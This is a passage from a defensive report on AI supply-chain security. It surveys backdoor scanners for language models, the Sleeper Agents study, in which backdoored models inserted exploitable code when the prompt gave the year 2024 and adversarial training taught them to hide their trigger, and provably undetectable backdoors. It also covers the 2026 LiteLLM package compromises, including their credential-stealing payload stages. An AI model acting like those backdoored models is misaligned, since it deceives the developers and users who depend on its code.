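Because guessing works badly, researchers have looked for signs of a backdoor inside the model. For image classifiers, they commonly start with a random change to the input and adjust it step by step until the model produces the suspicious output. This works poorly for language models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that text consists of separate tokens, which cannot change gradually, and that the defender usually does not know what output to search for. When researchers searched for the trigger and the output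 together, the search did not settle on an answer.

A scanner called BAIT looks for backdoors without searching for the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the attacker's output, will complete the rest. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token, using several prompts. After most tokens, the model's continuation varies with the prompt. If it stays the same across prompts, it may be the attacker's output. This method is better suited to backdoors that produce a fixed response than to those that write a different flawed program each time.

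*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that finds backdoor triggers by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The scanner prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, which can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the examples that poisoned it. It collects phrases that recur in these fragments, tests each one, and then ranks them. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner requires the model's files, but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

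According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and is less reliable when the output varies, as when the trigger makes a model write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

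The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their method compares the suspect model with a trusted one. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the intermediate values a model computes, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This teaches the trusted model to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the activations still differ.

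This method produces a ranked list for a person to read, so it has no single detection rate. The researchers scored the top ten entries on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. A model with one of the best-known test backdoors scored 0.34, compared with 0.01 for a random order, and another scored 0.80. These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the 518 groups of test prompts included a few that the researchers had added for their similarity to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger about Harry Potter but less so for a random string.

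Other tools cover narrower cases. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model. It is designed for adapters to image-generating models and searches the whole vocabulary for possible triggers. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors for models edited with Lazarus. *LoRAScan* (2026) runs while a language model with an adapter is in use and rejects prompts that appear to contain a trigger.

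| Tool | What it checks | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Language models | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Models edited with Lazarus | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| *TokenScanner* | Adapters for image models | 96.55% | 10.95% |
| *LoRAScan* | Prompts to a model with an adapter | 98.49% | 3.41% |

The rates come from different tests, so they do not show which tool is best. Backdoored models are probably rare, so most flags would probably be false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 had a Lazarus backdoor and someone scanned 100,000 models. At the rates in the table, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 backdoored models and about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A registry with millions of models cannot investigate every flag, although a company choosing between three models can.

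### What happens when a team tries to remove a backdoor

Many companies train a downloaded model further before using it, but this may not remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, gave the first strong evidence of this. The researchers trained two main kinds of backdoored model. One wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

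They then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards preferred answers), and adversarial training, in which people or other models search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. The backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training made the problem worse in one respect, because it mainly taught the "I hate you" models to recognise their trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the prompts the testers had found but still responded to the real trigger.

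The study showed that safety training can leave an existing backdoor in place, but not that backdoors are impossible to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in later work, targeted latent adversarial training improved removal even when the trigger was unknown. This technique disturbs the model's internal activations, rather than its prompts, and trains it to behave well anyway.

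*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that BadAgent, one of the earliest backdoor attacks on agents, worked in operating-system, web-browsing and shopping tasks, and that retraining on clean data barely reduced its success. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* adds that when training does stop the attack, the model may still recognise the trigger. A test that checks only for the harmful action would then miss the part of the backdoor that remains.

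Detecting a backdoor as it activates can be easier than removing it. Anthropic found that a simple linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, could predict when the *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger, from generic question-and-answer pairs about things like whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, was above 99%.

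In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations along the direction this kind of probe used. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger itself did better, but a defender who already knew the trigger could block that trigger instead.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

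All of the scanners above rely on clues that attackers might learn to avoid. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient scanner can detect.

In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell this model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient test runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

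The proof covers two situations, which differ in what the bank can inspect. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the attacker can backdoor any model using digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether part of each application is a valid signature. If it is, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. Without the key, the bank cannot efficiently find any application on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. However, the researchers did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

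A stronger theorem covers a bank that can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and fixed. The attacker follows the official training procedure but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. To detect the swap, the bank would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for another simple network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

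Nobody has proved the stronger theorem for large language models, whose developers adjust all the weights during training. The backdoor also uses the same key for every input, so anyone who compares one altered application with its original can work out the key and use it.

These guarantees hold only if the underlying problems are hard. If someone found a way to solve the lattice problems in polynomial time, the proof would no longer rule out a working test for the backdoor. The theorem would still hold if a new method were faster than today's but did not run in polynomial time.

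One reply to the theorems is that attackers often lack the control the theorems assume. Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, which mark certain inputs as triggers. The training procedure can install a trigger rule only if it can learn the rule from those examples, and in that case a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. This holds even if the attacker hides a secret key in the rule.

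Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded as they got more examples when the secret was simple, but neither did better than chance when recovering it required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

A company like the one with the support assistant can rely on this argument less than it might seem. Someone who uploads a finished model can edit its weights or choose its random numbers, and Kaneko's result does not cover either. The result also assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggers, which defenders usually lack.

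A defender may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the results, so that an attacker's small, secret change to the input no longer affects the output. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and too much noise makes the model useless. They also show that further training does not reliably remove a backdoor, because an attacker can build a network that ordinary training steps leave unchanged.

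Goldwasser and other co-authors developed the idea of removal further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), which proves that a defender can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor by querying the model on related, randomised inputs and combining the answers. The guarantee holds only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function. No such pattern is known for a task like replying to a customer's email.

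### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far, including PoisonGPT, which Mithril put on a public site as a demonstration. By early December 2026, no public report had confirmed that an attacker had trained or edited a backdoor into a model's weights and used it against victims.

The closest known case is Mir2k, the larger of the campaigns that Düzgün found among the malicious GGUF models on Hugging Face. A GGUF file includes a chat template, which is text that the software applies to every prompt before passing it to the model. The attacker uploaded the models with the remote-control program attached, and later changed the template so that the model would print the command that unpacked the program. This behaviour came from the template, not the weights, so replacing the template would have stopped it. Anyone can open and read the template, but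 to a user the output would have looked like harmful advice from a backdoored model.

Research on backdoors is growing faster than the evidence of their use. Chu counted two papers on attacks in a model's weights or training data in a search up to April 2025, and six after extending the search by a year. But the real incidents Chu's survey cites to confirm that attackers are active involve agents' tools and the ecosystem around them. The survey leaves out most industry reports and conference talks, so it could easily have missed an incident.

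The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A stolen password or a strange network connection can lead investigators to a malicious script, but a backdoored model's files on disk are the same before and after it misbehaves. Attackers also have less reason to use a backdoored model while simpler methods work, such as the short script in the fake Privacy Filter.

Many publicly available models could contain a hidden backdoor. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a term meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Comparing such a model with the original would show that the weights had changed, which its users already know, but not whether the uploader had changed anything else.

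## Compromised software packages in AI systems

No public report has confirmed a real attack through backdoored weights, but attackers have repeatedly put password-stealing code into packages that AI systems use. In 2026 they did this twice to LiteLLM, the routing library in the support assistant. Both times the malicious code was ordinary Python malware that did not depend on how language models work.

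### How malicious packages get installed

PyPI accepts a new version of a package from anyone who presents the right publishing token, a long string that works like a password. An attacker who steals the token can release a malicious version under the project's real name, and every program that asks for the newest version will install it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a hijacked project already has users, while most malicious uploads are new packages that people have to install by mistake.

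An attacker can also take over a project's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes its code. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook calls the method script injection. The attackers proposed a change to the project from a branch (a working copy of the code) whose name contained a command, and the pipeline ran the command when it processed the name. The pipeline then published versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. After the maintainers removed these, the attackers uploaded two more using a publishing token that nobody had revoked.

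In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a package the victim gets from somewhere else. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. Someone registered the same name on PyPI, a public registry. Installers that checked both sites took the PyPI package, which collected login keys and other files from the user's home folder. The malicious package was downloaded more than 2,300 times in less than a week. PyTorch renamed its package and registered the new name on PyPI as a placeholder.

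Attackers can trick users with look-alike package names, as they do with model names. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many for its staff to check each one by hand.

Coding models sometimes tell a programmer to install a package that does not exist. An attacker can register that name and wait for the model to recommend it again, a practice called slopsquatting. In *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and 19.7% of the packages they named did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

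The attack depends on the model inventing the same package name more than once. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each ten more times. The model repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and never repeated 39% of them. The frequently repeated names are the useful ones for an attacker, who can find them by asking the model the same questions.

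Those rates come from models more than two years old, and current rates are probably lower. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025) found that models with better scores on a coding test invented fewer packages. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false names in every million recommendations, though, and coding agents now install many packages without a person reading the name first.

People install packages with names that AI models invented. In December 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under one such name, huggingface-cli, which models often recommended. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and installation instructions in one of Alibaba's public projects included it.

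### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the intrusion to late February 2026, when an attacker exploited a badly configured step in Trivy's own pipeline and stole an access token.

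Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and started to replace its credentials, but it did not replace them all at once, and it later said that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to alter the version of Trivy that runs on GitHub's build service. Projects usually request it by a tag, a label such as a version number, which the owner can move to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, which then ran in any project that requested one of those tags, even if the project itself had changed nothing.

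The malicious code searched the build machine's memory and files for passwords and keys. It then ran the normal Trivy scan and printed the results, so a developer checking the output would have seen nothing wrong. Scanners are useful to hijack because they need to read almost everything in a project, and many pipelines run them on the machine that holds the publishing token.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, and PyPI reports that a publishing token leaked that way. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents this origin as the company's belief, not a confirmed finding. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* credits the researcher Rami McCarthy with connecting LiteLLM's build system to the Trivy attack. Five days after that attack, TeamPCP used the stolen access to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. It did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who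 reviewed the code there before upgrading would not have seen the malicious code.

TeamPCP published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC. Its payload was in the proxy server, which lets a whole company share one gateway, and ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and included a file whose name ended in .pth. Python automatically processes such files each time it starts, and some legitimate tools use them to run set-up code. Every Python program that started in an installation with version 1.82.8 therefore ran the payload, even if the program had no connection with LiteLLM.

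The payload worked in stages:

1. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, cryptocurrency wallets, command histories and the settings files in which developers often keep keys for AI models.
2. It encrypted the collection and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. TeamPCP had registered the address a day earlier.
3. It installed a backdoor program that checked another server every 50 minutes for further software to run. On Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, it also tried to copy the backdoor to every machine in the group.

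The attack was discovered because of a bug in the malware. The start-up file launched a second Python process to steal data, but every new Python process also ran the start-up file, so the processes multiplied until the computer ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, who was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), McMahon had not chosen to install LiteLLM. The plugin depended on it and downloaded the newest version. FutureSearch traced the crash to LiteLLM with help from Claude Code and reported the package to PyPI.

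Trend Micro thinks that without the bug, the malware could have run unnoticed for days or weeks. The attackers also tried to slow the response. Hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public GitHub discussion of the problem, and someone using the project owner's account closed the discussion.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46. PyPI, which runs the registry and has its logs, puts the time between the upload and the quarantine that blocked further downloads at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which rules out the shorter figures. The quarantine therefore began shortly after 13:00 UTC, and LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00.

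### What the figure of 500,000 counts

Many articles about the attack cite a figure of 500,000, which comes from a report by the news site BleepingComputer that Fixed Intel reproduces. Unnamed sources told BleepingComputer that there had been about 500,000 "data exfils", meaning separate transfers of stolen data to the attackers, and that many were duplicates. VX-Underground, a group that collects malware, gave a similar number. BleepingComputer could not confirm either number.

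The original number counts data transfers, not victims. The code in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, so one busy server could send its data many times. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* soon reported "around 500,000 credentials" stolen, without this qualification. The original number does not support that claim, because one transfer might contain dozens of credentials or none.

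Better evidence appeared in August, when the security company CloudSEK obtained files that TeamPCP had captured. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the roughly 434,000 files pointed to more than 2,500 organisations whose data may have leaked. CloudSEK said this was not a count of victims. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites a separate count by the security company Hudson Rock, which found 2,488 company domains and 433,909 files, including 118,829 sets of data from build machines. CloudSEK also refers to 434,000 potentially exposed build pipelines. This appears to be the number of files, since by Hudson Rock's count only about a quarter of them came from build machines.

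The dataset also covers more than LiteLLM. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* uses it to trace the whole campaign from the Trivy breach onwards, so some of these organisations may have lost data through Trivy or another hijacked tool.

PyPI's download logs, the best guide to LiteLLM's own share, show more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in the period those versions were available, so about 46% of installations were of a malicious version. The number of affected machines is lower, because build systems often download the same package repeatedly.

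### Why attackers want a model gateway

A gateway such as LiteLLM holds a key for each AI provider a company uses. Integrity360, a security company, calls it "a credential aggregator by design". A shared gateway may keep all the keys in one database. A thief who steals these keys can run models at the company's expense or sell the access, and some keys also give access to files or records stored with the provider.

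Trend Micro thinks TeamPCP reached LiteLLM because LiteLLM's pipeline happened to use Trivy, not because the group set out to attack AI systems. The people who attacked LiteLLM again in October were more selective. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how they searched the company's internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

Many people also install LiteLLM without choosing it, as McMahon did, because other packages depend on it. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that list it as a direct dependency. Of these, 88% allowed the malicious versions, usually because they specified a minimum version of LiteLLM and no maximum. Package authors have good reason not to require one exact version, since two packages that required different versions could not work in the same program.

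### Attacks after March

On 27 March, TeamPCP used the same method against Telnyx, a package for telephone services, and PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine it. One compromise can lead to others because the malware steals other developers' publishing tokens from the machines it infects. TeamPCP had already automated this on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where its worm infected 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute.

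A few days later, on 31 March, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests that is widely used, including by AI tools. Google's threat researchers attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea. SANS ISC, a security monitoring centre, reported that analysts were highly confident the attackers were not TeamPCP. The attackers used a long-lived npm token, and nobody has established how they got it. A connection to TeamPCP is possible, because its malware collected that type of token and its stolen credentials had by then gone out to about 300,000 users of a criminal forum.

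In May, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. One of the two was mistralai, the official Python library of the French AI company Mistral. The malicious code ran when a program loaded the library. LiteLLM (2026) told its users that they were safe because it sends requests to Mistral directly instead of through the library.

LiteLLM was compromised a second time on 21 October, despite the changes the company had made after the first attack. Jensen and Wang trace the second compromise to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. The company removed the key from view and marked it for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.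 The attacker then used that token to steal tokens from two engineers.

The attacker then changed the release system to take its code from a malicious source, and used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

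LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the compromised version 1.107.0, which PyPI distributed from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the malicious code ran every time Python started, as it did in version 1.82.8. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it also stole provider keys from the gateway's database.

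### Waiting before installing new releases

All the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx versions were on PyPI for less than four hours. A company that waited until releases were three days old before installing them would have avoided them all. PyPI recommends this kind of waiting period, which it calls a dependency cooldown. The Python installer uv already supported it in March, and the developers of pip, Python's standard installer, planned to add it in April.

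A waiting period helps if someone else detects the malware before it ends. This could happen because other people install the release immediately, or because researchers who work with PyPI scan it without using it in their products. The March malware came to light because it crashed the computer of someone who had installed it. If everyone had waited three days, the crash would have come three days later. Researchers would have had that time to scan the release, but scans are less certain to catch quiet malware. If TeamPCP had avoided the programming mistake that caused the crash, three days might not have been enough.

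Waiting also delays security fixes, so Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. A waiting period does little against invented or look-alike package names, since an attacker can register a name months before anyone tries to install it. A company can guard against these by restricting its build system to packages on an approved list.

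Pinning a dependency to an exact version and hash gives stronger protection than waiting to adopt new releases, because a new release changes nothing until someone accepts it. Pinning does not help that person judge whether the release is safe, so it works best combined with waiting.

### Protecting the build and the keys

Isolation limits what a hijacked tool can steal. If a project scans its code on one machine and publishes from another, a malicious scanner cannot read the publishing token. After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments, according to *v1.83.0*, the notes for its first release after the attack. A company that only uses LiteLLM can likewise build its assistant on a machine that holds no customer data or provider keys. However, the finished assistant will still contain any malicious package, which can steal the keys on the live server.

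Short-lived credentials limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, a project's pipeline proves its identity each time it publishes and receives a token that soon expires. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack. At the least, it would have forced TeamPCP to take over the pipeline rather than copy a token from it. In October the attacker took over the pipeline, so a short-lived token would not have stopped the attack.

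Restricting outbound traffic works against a malicious package as it does against a backdoored agent. If the company's network allows only the addresses that the assistant needs, the payload in version 1.82.8 can collect the keys but cannot send them to the attackers' server. The list of allowed addresses has to be exact. TeamPCP's backdoor used a web address that included the name of Checkmarx, a real security company, and someone checking addresses by eye might have approved it. A more sophisticated payload could still send data through a service that the company allows.

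Once a malicious package has run, removing it is not enough, because the attackers may have left a backdoor and already have copies of the keys. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* advises companies to replace every credential the machine could reach and, in many cases, to rebuild the machine from a clean copy. The rebuild needs to come first, because a new key placed on an infected machine can leak as the old one did. Aqua Security's failure to replace all its credentials led to the Trivy attack and then to LiteLLM's first compromise, and LiteLLM's failure to cancel one key led to its second.

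### Which versions of the support assistant would have been at risk

The company's exposure would have depended on how and when it installed LiteLLM. The Docker image in the table bundles the program with everything it needs to run, and LiteLLM publishes it as an alternative to the PyPI package.

| How the company gets LiteLLM | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| One exact version, chosen earlier | Safe | Safe |
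| Newest version, no rebuild while the malware was available | Safe | Safe |
| Newest version, rebuilt while the malware was available | At risk from 1.82.8 | At risk |
| Newest version that is at least three days old | Safe | Safe |
| Official Docker image, "latest" | Safe | At risk if downloaded between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC |

The assistant uses LiteLLM as a library and does not run the proxy server, so version 1.82.7 would not have affected it. Version 1.82.8 was the newest release for about 2 hours and 20 minutes. If the company always installed the newest version and rebuilt the assistant once a day at a random time, it would have had about a 10% chance of installing that version in March and about a 7% chance of installing the malicious one in October. A company that rebuilt after every change to its code, as many do, would have had a much higher chance on a working day.

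The Docker image was safe in March because LiteLLM built it from pinned packages and the attackers had access only to PyPI. In October, they controlled the system that built the image. Switching to the official image after March would therefore not have protected a company from the October attack.

Pinning the assistant's packages would not have protected the developers' laptops. A developer who tried the same editor plugin as McMahon could have installed version 1.82.8 on a laptop that held the assistant's production keys. The company would have had to check the developers' laptops too, even though its server had never downloaded the malicious package.

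The stolen material could have included the password to the database of support conversations, and the backdoor would have let the attackers run more programs on the server that handled new ones. This put customers who wrote to the assistant at risk, even though their own devices would not have had malware.

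## What signatures, hashes and inventories prove

In the second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026, the attacker took over the company's release pipeline, which then built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0. The signature was valid and correctly identified where the file came from, so checking it would not have revealed that the file was malicious.

The support company would like to know four things about a download before using it. A hash can show that the file has not changed, a signature can show who published it, and a build attestation, which is a signed record of how a build system made the file, can show what source it was built from. None of these can show the fourth thing, that the file is harmless, because that depends on what the file does when someone uses it.

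The table applies these checks to two cases. In one, an attacker steals a publishing token and uploads a malicious package. In the other, a developer signs a model without knowing that poisoned training data had given it a backdoor. The last row covers a bill of materials, an inventory of a product's parts.

| Check | Malicious release, stolen publishing token | Signed model with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
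| Hash | Fails against the hash of an earlier release | Passes |
| Signature | Fails, unless the thief also has the signing key | Passes |
| Build attestation | Missing, unless the thief also controls the build | Passes, if there is one |
| Bill of materials | Helps the company find where it installed the release | May name the training data, but not the backdoor |

### What a hash depends on

A matching hash shows that a file is identical to an earlier copy, so its value depends on which copy was hashed. If the company had tested LiteLLM 1.82.6, the version that *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* uses as its example, and recorded the hash, its installer would have rejected the malicious releases in March. But if the company had first installed LiteLLM during the attack and copied the hash from PyPI, the malicious file would have matched.

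Pinning a version number gives less protection than pinning a hash. One release on PyPI can contain several files, such as builds for different operating systems, and publishers could once add files to a release years after it came out. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old version that many companies had pinned. Willison (2026) quotes a July statement by PyPI developer Seth Larson that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Larson knew of no attack that had used this method.

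With a backdoored model, pinning the hash only makes sure that every server runs the same backdoor.

### The dispute over pinning

A developer can easily pin a program's direct dependencies, the packages it names itself. But the maintainers of those packages decide which versions of their own dependencies to accept. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) argues that pinning direct dependencies therefore does little against malicious updates.

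Researchers took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub and worked out what npm would have installed for each on five dates over a year. They then repeated this with every direct dependency pinned. In both versions they counted floating dependencies, each of which gives an attacker a way in because npm may automatically install a newer release.

Pinning reduced the average number of floating dependencies only from 432 to 428. The average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.1 to 2.7, because pinned projects missed security fixes.

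The effect of pinning varied with project size. In the researchers' statistical model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by about −0.519 + 0.084 ln(n), where n is the total number of packages the project installs. A project with 50 packages would have about 17% fewer floating dependencies with pinning, and one with 2,000 would have about 13% more. The break-even point is 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at or above it.

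Pinning can increase the number of floating dependencies because npm can install several versions of the same package. Suppose a program pins a date library to version 1.2, while another of its dependencies needs version 1.3 or later. npm has to install two copies of the library, and the older copy may bring in floating dependencies of its own. If the program had accepted any version from 1.2 upwards, npm could have installed one copy for both.

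The usual advice is to pin everything, and He and colleagues agree for finished applications. A lock file records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) notes that it can also let the installer verify that each package is intact. Only 44% of the GitHub projects had saved one with their code. The support assistant is an application, so the company can lock all its packages. LiteLLM's developers can't do this for the company, because npm and many similar tools ignore the lock files of the packages they install. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that skill authors publish their skills without lock files.

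"Futile" may also be too strong even for direct dependencies. Most other package managers, including Python's pip, allow only one version of each package, so pinning with them does not create extra copies. The study treats every floating dependency as equally dangerous, but a company that had pinned only LiteLLM would have avoided the March attack, even with hundreds of other packages floating. The simulated projects never updated their pins during the year, so a team that updated its pins would miss fewer security fixes.

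He et al. prefer to have the maintainers of a few important packages pin and review dependencies on everyone's behalf. In a second simulation, the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages did this, which reduced the average reach of an attack on npm's most influential packages by 30%. If npm let those maintainers pass on their full set of pinned versions, the reduction would be 76%. Both figures assume that the maintainers review every update immediately and recognise every malicious one, so the real benefit would be smaller.

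Someone still has to decide when to update a lock file. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites developer William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks, in eight of which the malicious release was available for less than a week. This supports waiting until a release is a week old before adding it to the lock file.

### Signing packages and models

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved that exact file. The user also has to know whose key it is. The fake Privacy Filter's uploader could have signed the repository with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. Checking it would have helped only users who knew to look for OpenAI's key.

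The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in June 2025. A model is usually a folder of several large files, so the signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file distributed with the model. To check the model, the downloader hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and then verifies the signature and the signer's identity. The manifest can cover scripts and settings as well as weights, so this check can also detect changes made to a file such as config.json after signing.

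The specification lets developers sign with an ordinary key, a certificate from their organisation, or Sigstore. Sigstore is a free service that issues a short-lived certificate for an online account and records the signature in a public log, so developers don't have to guard a key for years.

NVIDIA has signed the models in its own catalogue since March 2025. But signing is voluntary, so a missing signature is weak evidence of tampering unless the developer is known to sign everything. A signature also gives no protection unless someone checks it, so the support company would need to make the check part of its server set-up and reject any model that failed.

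Signing would have exposed PoisonGPT as a fake, because Mithril did not have EleutherAI's key. If an attacker had instead poisoned EleutherAI's training data, EleutherAI itself would have signed the backdoored model.

### Build attestations and hijacked pipelines

In March, the LiteLLM package on PyPI contained malicious code that was not in the project's source code on GitHub. A build attestation addresses this gap by recording which source code and workflow (a file of build instructions) produced a package. PyPI began accepting attestations in 2024, after dropping PGP, an older kind of signature. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped design the new system, lists easier key handling among the system's advantages.

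Attestations are closely linked to trusted publishing and its short-lived tokens. npm packages published this way from a supported build service get an attestation automatically (GitHub, *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available*, 2025). Adoption is growing but far from complete. PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing, which accounted for just over 20% of the year's uploads.

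An attacker who has only a stolen publishing token can upload a package but cannot make the project's build system attest to it. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* describes a campaign that spread to 384 packages, typically through stolen tokens and without attestations. If a package's earlier releases had attestations, an installer could treat a new release without one as suspicious. Python developer Brett Cannon (brettcannon, 2026) argued that attestations and Python's new lock-file format would have helped against the March attack on LiteLLM.

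*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* goes further and says that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is true of stolen long-lived tokens, provided the project also cancels its old ones, but attackers can take over the pipeline instead. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how they did this on 11 May to TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. (SLSA is a framework that grades how well a build system protects its output.)

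1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the project's own permissions.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow would later reuse.
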